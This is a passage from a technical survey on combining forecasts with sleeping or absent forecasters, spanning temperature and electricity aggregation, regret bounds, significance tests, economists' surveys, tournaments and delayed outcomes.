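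In Chamonix in December 2021, every forecast except the two cold quantiles was far too warm for days. With all forecasts awake, the cold quantiles had lost almost all their weight over some 630 rounds of mostly bad forecasts, and the event ended before they regained it. With learned waking, the cold quantiles had kept the weight they gained on the days when the trees woke them, and the trees woke them for this event.

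The rule didn't reduce the large errors at Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes, and it helped more at night than by day. The trees had only modest skill at telling apart the three cases (too warm, too cold, neither). They scored 0.23 on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect classification gets 1.

To decide what to improve first, the group calculated the error in two hypothetical cases. Perfect classification would reduce it from 1.21°C to 1.08°C. Keeping the actual trees but setting the loss to zero whenever a biased forecast was awake would reduce it to 0.89°C. The group concluded that better specialised forecasts would help most. The comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because no forecast could have zero loss in all those rounds. The 0.89°C figure mainly shows that rounds with a biased forecast awake produced nearly half of the total squared error ($1 - 0.89^2/1.21^2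 = 46\%$).

The study also tested fixed share, which added noise. Fixed share suits lasting changes, whereas a biased forecast is typically best for one or a few days. For several years, Météo-France has instead run Bernstein Online Aggregation on a sliding window of the last 60 days. This reacts faster than using the full record but was less accurate on average in the first part of the study.

Two choices weaken the evidence a little. The group tuned the trees and the 0.5°C threshold on data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period. This kept the test data out of the tuning, but a forecasting office in 2020 could not have done it. The study also doesn't compare learned waking with the obvious, simpler alternative of subtracting the model's predicted error from the combined forecast.

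### What the error-dependent bound promises

The paper also proves a regret bound that depends on how well the trees classify. The comparison is with a sequence of forecasters that may change in every round. Number the three cases 1 to 3. Let $n_{a,b}$ be the number of rounds in which the trees predicted case $a$ and case $b$ occurred, and let $r_{a,b}$ be the largest regret in any one of those rounds. Then

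$$R_T \le \sum_{a=1}^{3}\sum_{b=1}^{3} n_{a,b}\,r_{a,b}.$$

The proof sorts the rounds into nine groups and replaces each round's regret with the largest in its group. If mistakes lead to larger regrets than correct predictions do, then fewer mistakes give a smaller bound.

However, the bound doesn't guarantee that regret per round shrinks. Suppose the trees are right in 1,000 rounds, where the regret is at most 2 squared degrees, and wrong in 253, where it is at most 6. The bound is then $2{,}000 + 1{,}518 = 3{,}518$. It would still be 2,506 with perfect classification, and a record twice as long would double it. The bound also holds for any weighting rule, because the proof never uses the weights. We can't compute it in advance, since $r_{a,b}$ is known only afterwards. The guarantee that regret per round vanishes comes from the weighting rule and covers only the rounds in which a forecast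 was awake.

### Is the gain real?

An improvement of 0.03°C could be luck, so the group tested each of the 594 series with the Diebold–Mariano test. The test statistic is the benchmark's squared error minus the combination's, averaged over all rounds and divided by the standard error of that average. The standard error must account for correlation between rounds, because a spell of bad weather affects several days in a row.

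For the overall figures, the average difference is $1.24^2 - 1.21^2 = 0.074$ squared degrees. Suppose the differences in one series have this average and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the 1,253 rounds are independent, the standard error is 0.042, so the average is 1.73 standard errors above zero. Without a real improvement, the chance of a ratio at least this high is 4%. If neighbouring rounds instead have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically with distance, the standard error is 36% higher and the chance is 10%.

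With 594 tests at the 5% level, about 30 would come out significant even if nothing had changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by finding the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/594$, and accepting the results with the $k$ smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should then be false. With 216 accepted series, the cut-off is 0.018, so a series with a p-value of 0.04 would not be accepted.

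| Comparison | Significantly lower squared error | Series (of 594) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned waking beats all awake | 36.4% | 216 |
| All awake beats learned waking | 0% | 0 |
| Learned waking beats the best fixed mixture | 31.3% | 186 |
| Best fixed mixture beats learned waking | 23.1% | 137 |
| Best fixed mixture beats all awake | 78.1% | 464 |

Learned waking never did significantly worse than keeping everyone awake, which is stronger evidence in its favor than the average improvement. Its results against the best fixed mixture varied more than 1.21 against 1.23 suggests, since the mixture did clearly better in nearly a quarter of the series. However, the mixture had an unfair advantage because its weights were fitted to the test data.

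For the 95% quantile of the absolute error, only 5.9% of the series improved significantly. That quantile depends on roughly the 63 largest errors in each series, so the test can detect only large changes.

Devaine et al. reported no significance tests. Their French data contain 15,360 half-hourly rounds, but errors in neighbouring half-hours are closely related, so the data are closer to 320 independent observations, one per day. Treating the half-hours as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{48}$, about 7.

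### Comparing regret with its bound

The theoretical bounds are so loose on these records that staying below them proves little. For the Slovakian data, the bound of the regret-weighted rule, $L\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ with $L = 1020^2$, is 92 million, while the rule's total squared error over the three years was about 1.0 million. If the office had known that no forecast would be wrong by more than 150 MW, the bound would still have been 2.0 million.

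For temperature, the rule with all forecasters awake had an average regret of about 31 squared degrees per series against the best fixed mixture. Because the published errors are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 62. With learned waking, the regret was about −61. If errors never exceed 10 degrees, the general bound for exponential weights with slope losses is about 15,500.

A bound can still expose a mistake. If the realised awake-round regret exceeds it, either the program has an error or some loss was larger than the assumed maximum. The specialist rule allows a much sharper check, because its update implies an exact equation for each forecaster:

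$$R_T(i) = \frac1\eta\ln\frac{w_{i,T+1}}{w_{i,1}} + \sum_{t:\,i\in E_t}\Big(\bar\ell_t + \frac1\eta\ln S_t\Big).$$

Here $\bar\ell_t$ is the weighted average loss of the awake forecasters, which is also used as the combiner's loss in $R_T(i)$, and the update divides by $S_t$. On the four-round table with $\eta = 1$, C's weight contributes 0.063 and the sum contributes 0.006, which together give its regret of 0.069. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, the program has mishandled a loss or an absence, for example by resetting a sleeper's weight or forgetting to rescale.

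Regret against a rarely awake forecaster is noisy. With 40 awake rounds and a standard deviation of 5 in the loss differences, the total regret has a standard error of 32, so a regret of 30 isn't a reason to change anything.

### The opera package

The opera package by Gaillard and Goude, available for R and Python, includes exponential weights, fixed share, ML-Poly, a version of Adapt-ML-Prod and Bernstein Online Aggregation. According to R Documentation's *Compute an aggregation rule*, the user supplies a table of forecasts and, if some forecasters sleep, a second table called "awake" with a number from 0 to 1 for each forecaster and round, where a fraction means the forecaster is partly awake. The default is ML-Poly with slope losses, and the package sets the learning rates if the user doesn't.

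The package's ridge regression, which can give negative weights, doesn't work with specialised forecasters. ML-Poly doesn't accept prior weights, so users can't give a new forecaster a low one to limit its influence. According to the manual, the faster C++ code belongs to an earlier version and may be out of date.

A separate function computes the hindsight benchmarks, including the best forecaster and the best fixed mixture. It also takes the same "awake" table as an input, according to R Documentation's *Compute oracle predictions*. For forecasts made in blocks, as at EDF, the user can switch off updating until the block is over.

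The package's own example combines three models of weekly French demand over 112 weeks:

| | Root mean squared error (MW) | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1,480 | 2.02% |
| Plain average | 1,560 | 1.98% |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1,440 | 1.93% |
| ML-Poly | 1,460 | 1.92% |

The plain average is worse than the best model by squared error but better by percentage error, so an office should choose its error measure before it looks at the results. The example also shows that early weights are unreliable. When the rule updates only every four weeks, the third model has 86% of the weight after the first block, but with weekly updates it has no weight at the end of the record.

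### Newer applications

Recent electricity studies combine forecasts in the same way, but most of them don't include forecasters that abstain. *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks to Forecast Electricity Consumption* (2024) merges several models with ML-Poly. Its stated guarantee is an average error close to that of the best combination, plus a term of order $\sqrt{N/\text{days}}$. For ten models, that term is 0.17 of the largest possible loss after one year, so the guarantee is still weak at that point.

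The plain average proved hard to beat in a study by de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*. They ran one model of French national demand with three different weather forecasts and combined the results. These are the root mean squared errors, in MW, 24 hours ahead:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weather forecast | 1,112 | 1,000 |
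| Plain average | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights, fitted on 2021–2022 | 1,085 | 961 |
| Bernstein Online Aggregation | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

The plain average performed best in 2024, and in 2023 it achieved half of the largest gain. The researchers chose the fixed weights. With only three forecasts of similar quality, an online rule has little to learn.

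The disagreement between the three forecasts also helped de Vilmarest and colleagues predict the quantiles of demand. Combining the forecasts reduced the loss for the 1% and 99% quantiles by 13% and 9% compared with using the Météo-France forecast alone. Adding a second model, which lets the uncertainty of the forecast vary with the weather and the calendar, raised the reductions to 18% and 11%. Letting this model also use the spread between the three demand forecasts raised them to 21% and 17%.

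A plain average does much worse when some forecasters are bad. AdaWeather, by Dhanuka and colleagues, combines five sets of temperature forecasts for India in 2024 and 2025, made up to 72 hours ahead. It scores them with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over all possible temperature thresholds and is measured in degrees.

| | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
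| Best single forecaster | 0.583 |
| Worst single forecaster | 1.193 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |
| Online combination | 0.515 |
| Online combination, with a trained neural network as a sixth forecaster | 0.503 |

AdaWeather draws 1,000 random mixtures of the forecasters at the start, tracks the total loss of each, and weights the mixtures by their losses. This lets it compete with the best fixed mixture, and its regret bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. For $N$ forecasters and $T$ rounds, the main term of the bound is $\frac{(b-a)(N-1)}{2}\ln T$, where $b-a$ is the range of possible temperatures. With a range of 50 degrees, five forecasters and 730 days, this term is 659, or 0.90 per day. That is more than the combination's total loss, so here too the measured regret is better evidence than the bound.

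The paper's results for the standard rule, which weights single forecasters, are inconsistent. The rule scores 0.537 for India as a whole, much better than equal weights, but does worse than equal weights in each of ten cities. This inconsistency makes the gap between the two online methods hard to interpret.

AdaWeather's online step needs all forecasts in every round, so it doesn't allow sleeping forecasters. The neural network and the hindsight benchmark handle missing forecasts by giving the missing forecaster zero weight and rescaling the rest. Doing the same to the 1,000 mixtures would be unfair to some of them, because a mixture with 90% of its weight on the missing forecaster would have its loss on the other 10% counted in full. The guarantee of Freund and colleagues avoids this by counting each round in proportion to the mixture's weight on awake forecasters, but AdaWeather's guarantee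 has no such factor.

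## Surveys and tournaments with missing answers and late outcomes

In surveys and tournaments, people decide for themselves whether to answer, whereas in the electricity and temperature studies, EDF's staff or a program decided when a forecaster should sleep. Outcomes may also take a year to arrive, and the records are short, since a quarterly survey produces only 100 rounds in 25 years.

### Economists who come and go

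The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists every quarter to forecast inflation, output and other figures. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) compared ways of combining its answers. A participation chart in their 2007 slides covers 20 forecasters from 1995 to 1999. The most regular answered in 15 of the 20 quarters, and two answered only once.

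To simulate such a panel, Capistrán and Timmermann estimated how likely forecasters are to answer from one quarter to the next. Frequent forecasters who answer in one quarter have an 84% chance of answering in the next, and those who don't answer have a 41% chance. For infrequent forecasters, the figures are 69% and 3%. If 40% of the panel are frequent forecasters, as in the simulation, about seven out of 20 people would answer in a typical quarter.

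They compared these methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Average everyone who answered |
| Previous best | Use the forecaster with the lowest mean squared error so far |
| Inverse error | Weight by one over the mean squared error; forecasters with short records get equal weights |
| Odds matrix | Weight by how often each forecaster came closer than each other one |
| Regression | Fit the weights to past outcomes by least squares |
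| Shrinkage | Move the regression weights part of the way towards equal weights |
| Back-filling | Estimate the missing forecasts of people who return, then run the regression |
| Adjusted mean | Correct the plain average with an intercept and a slope |

Regression has the most trouble with absences because it needs rounds that all the included forecasters answered. In the simulation, it used only forecasters with at least 20 answers in a row. A frequent forecaster who answers now has less than a 4% chance of answering the next 19 times. In about a third of the periods, no group was usable, so the program went back to equal weights.

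The slides give root mean squared errors for US inflation, measured against the first published figures. There were 77 forecasts one quarter ahead and 74 four quarters ahead:

| | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.903 | 1.146 |
| Previous best | 0.876 | 1.092 |
| Odds matrix | 0.893 | 1.092 |
| Regression, no constraints | 2.921 | 1.207 |
| Regression, weights adding up to 1 | 11.480 | 1.113 |
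| Adjusted mean, full record | 0.899 | 0.976 |
| Adjusted mean, last 30 quarters | 0.881 | 0.926 |

The 2008 paper extends the comparison to 14 economic variables. Regression was worse than equal weights for all of them. Only two methods had lower errors than equal weights on average: inverse error, and a version of the adjusted mean that uses the correction only if it improves the fit enough to justify two extra parameters. That version beat equal weights for close to half of the variables.

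### Correcting the average

The adjusted mean is $\alpha + \beta\,\bar x_t$, where $\bar x_t$ is the plain average of the answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to past rounds by least squares. It has only two parameters to estimate, however many forecasters there are, and even someone who has answered only once contributes to the average.

Adjusting the mean can also correct an error that no weighting can. Suppose inflation is 2 plus two independent shocks, and each of two forecasters sees one of the shocks. If the shocks are 0.5 and 0.3, they forecast 2.5 and 2.3, and inflation is 2.8, which no weighted average of the forecasts can reach. Each forecaster made the best use of what they knew, but the simple average, 2.4, counts each shock at half its size. With $\alpha = -2$ and $\beta = 2$, the adjusted mean always equals the outcome.

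The simulation with survey-like gaps had 20 forecasters, half of them biased, and covered 100 quarters. Compared with equal weights, the adjusted mean cut the mean squared error by 41% and unconstrained regression cut it by 1%. The experiment favoured the adjusted mean because the best weights did not add up to 1. On the real inflation data, the version based on the last 30 quarters cut the root mean squared error by 2% one quarter ahead (p = 0.28) and 19% four quarters ahead (p = 0.007). Only the four-quarter gain was statistically significant.

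The regret guarantees compare the combiner only with forecasters and their weighted averages, so they don't cover such corrections. However, an office can add the adjusted mean to the pool as another forecaster that never abstains.

### Online rules on the same survey

Lahiri, Peng and Zhao (2017), in *Online learning and forecast combination in unbalanced panels*, tested online weighting rules on 178 quarters of the US survey, from the last quarter of 1968 to the first quarter of 2013. An earlier version, *Machine Learning and Forecast Combination in Incomplete Panels*, lists the rules as those of Sancetta (2010), Yang (2004), and Wei and Yang (2012). The last two belong to the same family as exponential weights.

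Each rule for combining forecasts implicitly fills in the missing ones in its own way, which makes the results hard to compare. Suppose A forecasts 2.0, B forecasts 2.4, and C doesn't answer. Equal weights give 2.2, as if C had forecast 2.2. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rescaling those of A and B to sum to 1 gives 2.15, as if C had forecast 2.15. Keeping the original weights and repeating C's last answer of 3.0 gives 2.32. Two rules can therefore give different results because of what they assume about C's missing forecast, even if they agree on how good C is.

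Lahiri and his co-authors filled in the missing forecasts before comparing the rules. Equal weights remained hard to beat, but the online rules could do better at short horizons, especially when volatile quarters came in clusters or the economy changed abruptly. Filling the gaps makes the comparison fair, although part of the panel then consists of forecasts that nobody made.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

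Fitted weights have to make up for their own estimation error. Suppose the forecast errors follow a bell curve and we fit weights that add up to 1 by least squares, using $n$ rounds that all $N$ forecasters answered. The expected squared error is then higher than with the best weights by the fraction

$$\frac{N-1}{n-N}.$$

For 20 forecasters, this increase is 63% with 50 shared rounds, 24% with 100 and 11% with 200. Capistrán and Timmermann found increases of 67%, 22% and 11% in the simulation with equally good forecasters who never abstain. Equal weights have no estimation error, though they may be slightly wrong.

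Absences make $n$ much smaller. In the simulated survey, a frequent forecaster answers about 72% of the time and an infrequent one about 9%. Out of 100 quarters, two frequent forecasters both answer in about 52, and two infrequent ones both answer in fewer than one.

The forecasters also make nearly the same errors. Su (2021), in *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees*, studied growth forecasts from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the correlations between forecasters' errors were centred around 0.995. Suppose 99.5% of each forecaster's error variance is common to all 21 forecasters in the panel and the rest is independent. Any weighted average then has between 99.52% and 100% of a single forecaster's mean squared error, so the choice of weights makes almost no difference to accuracy.

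Finally, rankings are unstable. In the US inflation data, at least 15 different people were the previous best forecaster at some point during the 77 quarters. Some of these changes may reflect real differences in skill, but a forecaster can also lead after a few lucky quarters.

Exponential weights is less affected by estimation error than regression because it starts from equal weights and moves away from them gradually. But with so few rounds and such similar forecasters, it has little time to learn which ones are better, and weighting them unequally would gain little.

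### The European Central Bank's survey

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested trimmed means, performance-based weights, regression and other methods on the European survey in *Combining expert forecasts*. Only a few methods beat equal weights for growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but after correcting for the number of methods tried, they warned against assuming that the gains would last. The 2010 working paper, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, had reported a significant gain for inflation even after such a correction.

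Diebold and Shin (2018) later concluded, in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, that a combiner should discard most forecasters and average the rest. Their procedures outperformed the simple average and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out to be best.

Su built on this idea by forming a committee of each size from 1 to 21, with nearly equal weights within each, and combining the committees by exponential weights. This combination did as well as equal weights until early 2020 and better during the COVID-19 recession. The evidence is limited because the test covered only 16 quarters and the gain came from the last few. Su also avoided most of the missing-data problem by dropping forecasters who had missed two quarters in a row, and filled the remaining gaps with the average of the others.

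The regret bound for Su's rule is too loose to be useful with this few quarters. It limits the average regret per round to $3B\sqrt{(\ln M)/T}$, where $B$ is the largest committee loss, $M$ is the number of committees and $T$ is the number of rounds. With 21 committees and 16 quarters, the bound is $1.3B$, but average regret can never exceed $B$. The bound doesn't fall below $B$ until the 28th quarter.

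*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts of euro-area inflation without filling in missing answers. It uses the survey's 16 most frequent respondents, out of more than 130 people who had taken part. Their density forecasts give probabilities for the whole range of possible inflation rates. Absences distort combinations of such forecasts even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two forecasters both expect 2% inflation, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. An equal mixture of their forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.12. If the less certain forecaster skips a quarter, the standard deviation drops to 0.5, as if uncertainty about inflation had fallen by more than half.

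Their method uses the other forecasters' answers to predict what an absent forecaster would have said. Suppose A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, both typically forecast 2%, and their forecasts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If A says 3% and B is absent, B's predicted answer is 2.9%, so the combined forecast is 2.96%. The filling rule would have given 3%. The method also widens the combined distribution, because B's answer is uncertain.

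Over 57 quarters, it did better than the simpler methods at forecasting inflation a year ahead. The second column is the total logarithmic score gained over equal weights, so higher is better:

| | Root mean squared error relative to equal weights | Gain in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat an absentee's last forecast | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Use an absentee's own past average | 1.05 | 2.2 |
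| Inverse error | 1.13 | −0.9 |
| Predict absentees from the others | 0.92–0.93 | 31.9–33.1 |

A gain of 33 over 57 quarters means that the method typically assigned the actual outcome about 1.8 times the probability density that equal weights did. Most of the gain came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and the method sometimes fell behind in the middle of the period.

It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the treatment of absences, because the model also has an intercept and weights that change over time and don't have to add up to 1. Johnson and colleagues couldn't test the model without its absence rule, because no forecaster in their sample answered every quarter. In their main results they set the correlation between forecasters to 0.99, and at that value the predicted answers are close to what the filling rule would give. Their conclusions also held at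 lower correlations.

Another approach relies less on past rounds. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, choose the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(x_i - \bar x)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is a weight based on forecaster $i$'s record and $\lambda$ sets how much the record counts. (They also consider other forms of both terms.) The first term lowers the weight of forecasts far from the average. For forecasts of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0 with equal $s_i$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, and the combined forecast is 2.30 instead of 2.40. The forecasters don't need to have answered the same rounds, because each record enters only through $s_i$. The method outperformed the benchmarks on the US survey, with people entering and leaving. Its theory is modest: as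 the number of forecasters grows, its error shrinks at the same rate as that of the plain average.

### Answering only the easy questions

Suppose a tournament has 100 yes/no questions, 80 easy and 20 hard, and uses the Brier score. Forecaster S answers every question, and forecaster P answers only the easy ones. The combination also includes other forecasters.

| | Loss on easy questions | Loss on hard questions | Average over own answers |
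|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| P | 0.06 | asleep | 0.060 |
| Combined | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.082 |

P has the best average but does worse than S on every question they both answered. Awake-round regret corrects for this. It is $80 \times (0.05 - 0.06) = -0.8$ against P and $20 \times (0.21 - 0.20) = 0.2$ against S. With a learning rate of 2, the regret-weighted rule gives S about seven times P's weight if they started with equal weights.

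The sleeping-experts rule can't correct for information in a forecaster's silence. Suppose an analyst forecasts a takeover only after hearing a rumour. Out of 100 firms, she gives a probability of 0.6 to ten, and six of them are taken over. She is silent about the other 90, and four of them are taken over. Everyone else says 0.1 for every firm. When the analyst is silent, the combined forecast is therefore 0.1, but the actual frequency is 4/90, or about 0.044. Regret against her doesn't count those 90 firms, so the rule doesn't lower the forecast. A remedy is to add a forecaster that is awake only when she is silent and gives the past frequency of takeovers in such cases.

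A forecaster's record can also be misleading if the forecaster knows which questions to skip. Suppose D beats the combination by 0.05 on half of the questions, loses to it by 0.05 on the rest, and knows in advance which are which. If D answers only the questions where it does better, it deserves a high weight on them. But if the tournament later makes answers compulsory, the rule will also apply that weight to the questions where D does worse.

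Forecasters can also gain weight by choosing questions that weak forecasters answer. Suppose W always says 50% and answers only obscure questions where the only other respondent is one badly overconfident forecaster. The specialist rule keeps their combined weight fixed but moves nearly all of it to W. If 20 forecasters started with equal weight, W's weight rises from 5% to almost 10%, and W carries it over to popular questions without having shown any skill. W's weight can't pass 10% through those obscure questions, however many W answers.

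Rewarding people for beating the combination may discourage useful answers. Suppose the combined forecast is 2 degrees too high and H, who has little weight, would answer 3 degrees too low. H's squared error would be 9 and the combination's 4, so H would do better to abstain. But moving the combination a little towards H's forecast would improve it. With slope losses, H gets credit for this. The slope is 4 and the forecasts are 5 degrees apart, so H's advantage is 4 × 5 = 20.

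### Outcomes that arrive late

In a quarterly survey, the outcome of a one-year-ahead forecast arrives about four rounds later, after the combiner has set the weights for the next few forecasts. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026) apply exponential weights to models of US output growth. They use the simplest way of handling the delay, which is to base the weights for forecasts $h$ quarters ahead only on forecasts made at least $h$ quarters ago.

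Let $d$ be the number of rounds until a forecast's loss can affect the weights, so that $d = 1$ is the ordinary case. The standard reduction, which goes back to a 2002 paper by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich, turns any rule for $d = 1$ into one for longer delays:

1. Run $d$ separate copies of the rule.
2. Let the copies take turns, so that with $d = 4$ the first copy handles rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on.
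3. Update each copy when the outcome of its last round arrives, which is always before its next turn.

Each copy handles $T/d$ rounds without any delay. If the original rule has regret of at most $R(n)$ over $n$ rounds, the total is at most $d \cdot R(T/d)$. For exponential weights with losses between 0 and $L$, this gives

$$d \cdot L\sqrt{\frac{T}{2d}\ln N} = L\sqrt{\frac{dT}{2}\ln N},$$

so the delay multiplies the bound by $\sqrt d$. The constant bound for the Brier score grows by a factor of $d$. The same argument works for awake-round regret, because the regrets of the copies add up. Su's rule has this structure with $d = 2$: the weights for round $t$ come from the weights and losses of round $t-2$, so odd and even rounds form separate records.

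No method can avoid the factor $\sqrt d$ in general. An opponent can keep each forecaster's loss constant for $d$ rounds in a row, and the combiner has to forecast all $d$ rounds before seeing any result. This is the same as playing $T/d$ rounds with losses $d$ times as large.

Splitting the record seems wasteful, because each copy learns from only a fraction of it. The obvious alternative is a single record that uses each loss when it arrives, as the electricity rules did with up to 47 losses outstanding. For exponential weights, being $d-1$ updates behind adds at most $\eta(d-1)L^2/4$ to the loss per round. At the best learning rate, the bound is then $L\sqrt{(2d-1)(T/2)\ln N}$. With 20 forecasters, 1,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1:

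| Delay $d$ | Separate copies | Single record | Brier score, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 77 | 102 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 274 | 385 | 75 |

The single record has the larger bound, but each forecast uses every outcome known so far, which may matter more in a short survey.

Tournament questions close at different times, so the delay varies. Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári extended the reduction to this case in 2013. Each new question goes to a copy that isn't waiting for an outcome, and the program creates a new copy if there is none, so it needs as many copies as the largest number of questions open at once. A tournament with 500 questions, up to 200 of them open at once, could need 200 copies. With 20 forecasters, the Brier bound would be 300, or 0.6 per question, while always forecasting 50% has a loss of only 0.25 per question. If all the questions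 open on the same day and the forecasts are final, the program has no outcomes to learn from when it makes its forecasts.

Early outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of 100 events will happen within a year, and 20 will. A "yes" can arrive at any time, but a "no" arrives only at the end of the year. After six months, perhaps ten questions have closed, all with "yes". A forecaster who always says 90% has a Brier loss of 0.01 on each, and one who always says 20% has a loss of 0.64. At a learning rate of 2, the first has about 300,000 times the second's weight. Over all 100 questions, however, the first has an average loss of 0.65 and the second 0.16. This problem can be avoided by updating the weights only on the date when a question was due to close, even if the answer is already known.

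### Evidence from tournaments

Published evidence on tournaments is thin. Su, Guo and Zhang cite a 2017 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, in which people forecast yes/no events and could revise their probabilities. The combined forecast improved when it gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who frequently updated their forecasts. Su, Guo and Zhang also tested their method on the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's product sales, and it outperformed the benchmarks. But those teams had complete records, so the test doesn't measure how the method handles absences.

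No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to run a sleeping-expert rule on a forecasting tournament or on language models that answer tournament questions. The closest recent work is on statistical models. Ballarin and colleagues report that combining neural networks to forecast US growth cut the mean squared error by up to 40% compared with single networks. Their pool is fixed and every model forecasts every quarter, so they didn't have to deal with the missing forecasts that make surveys and tournaments difficult.
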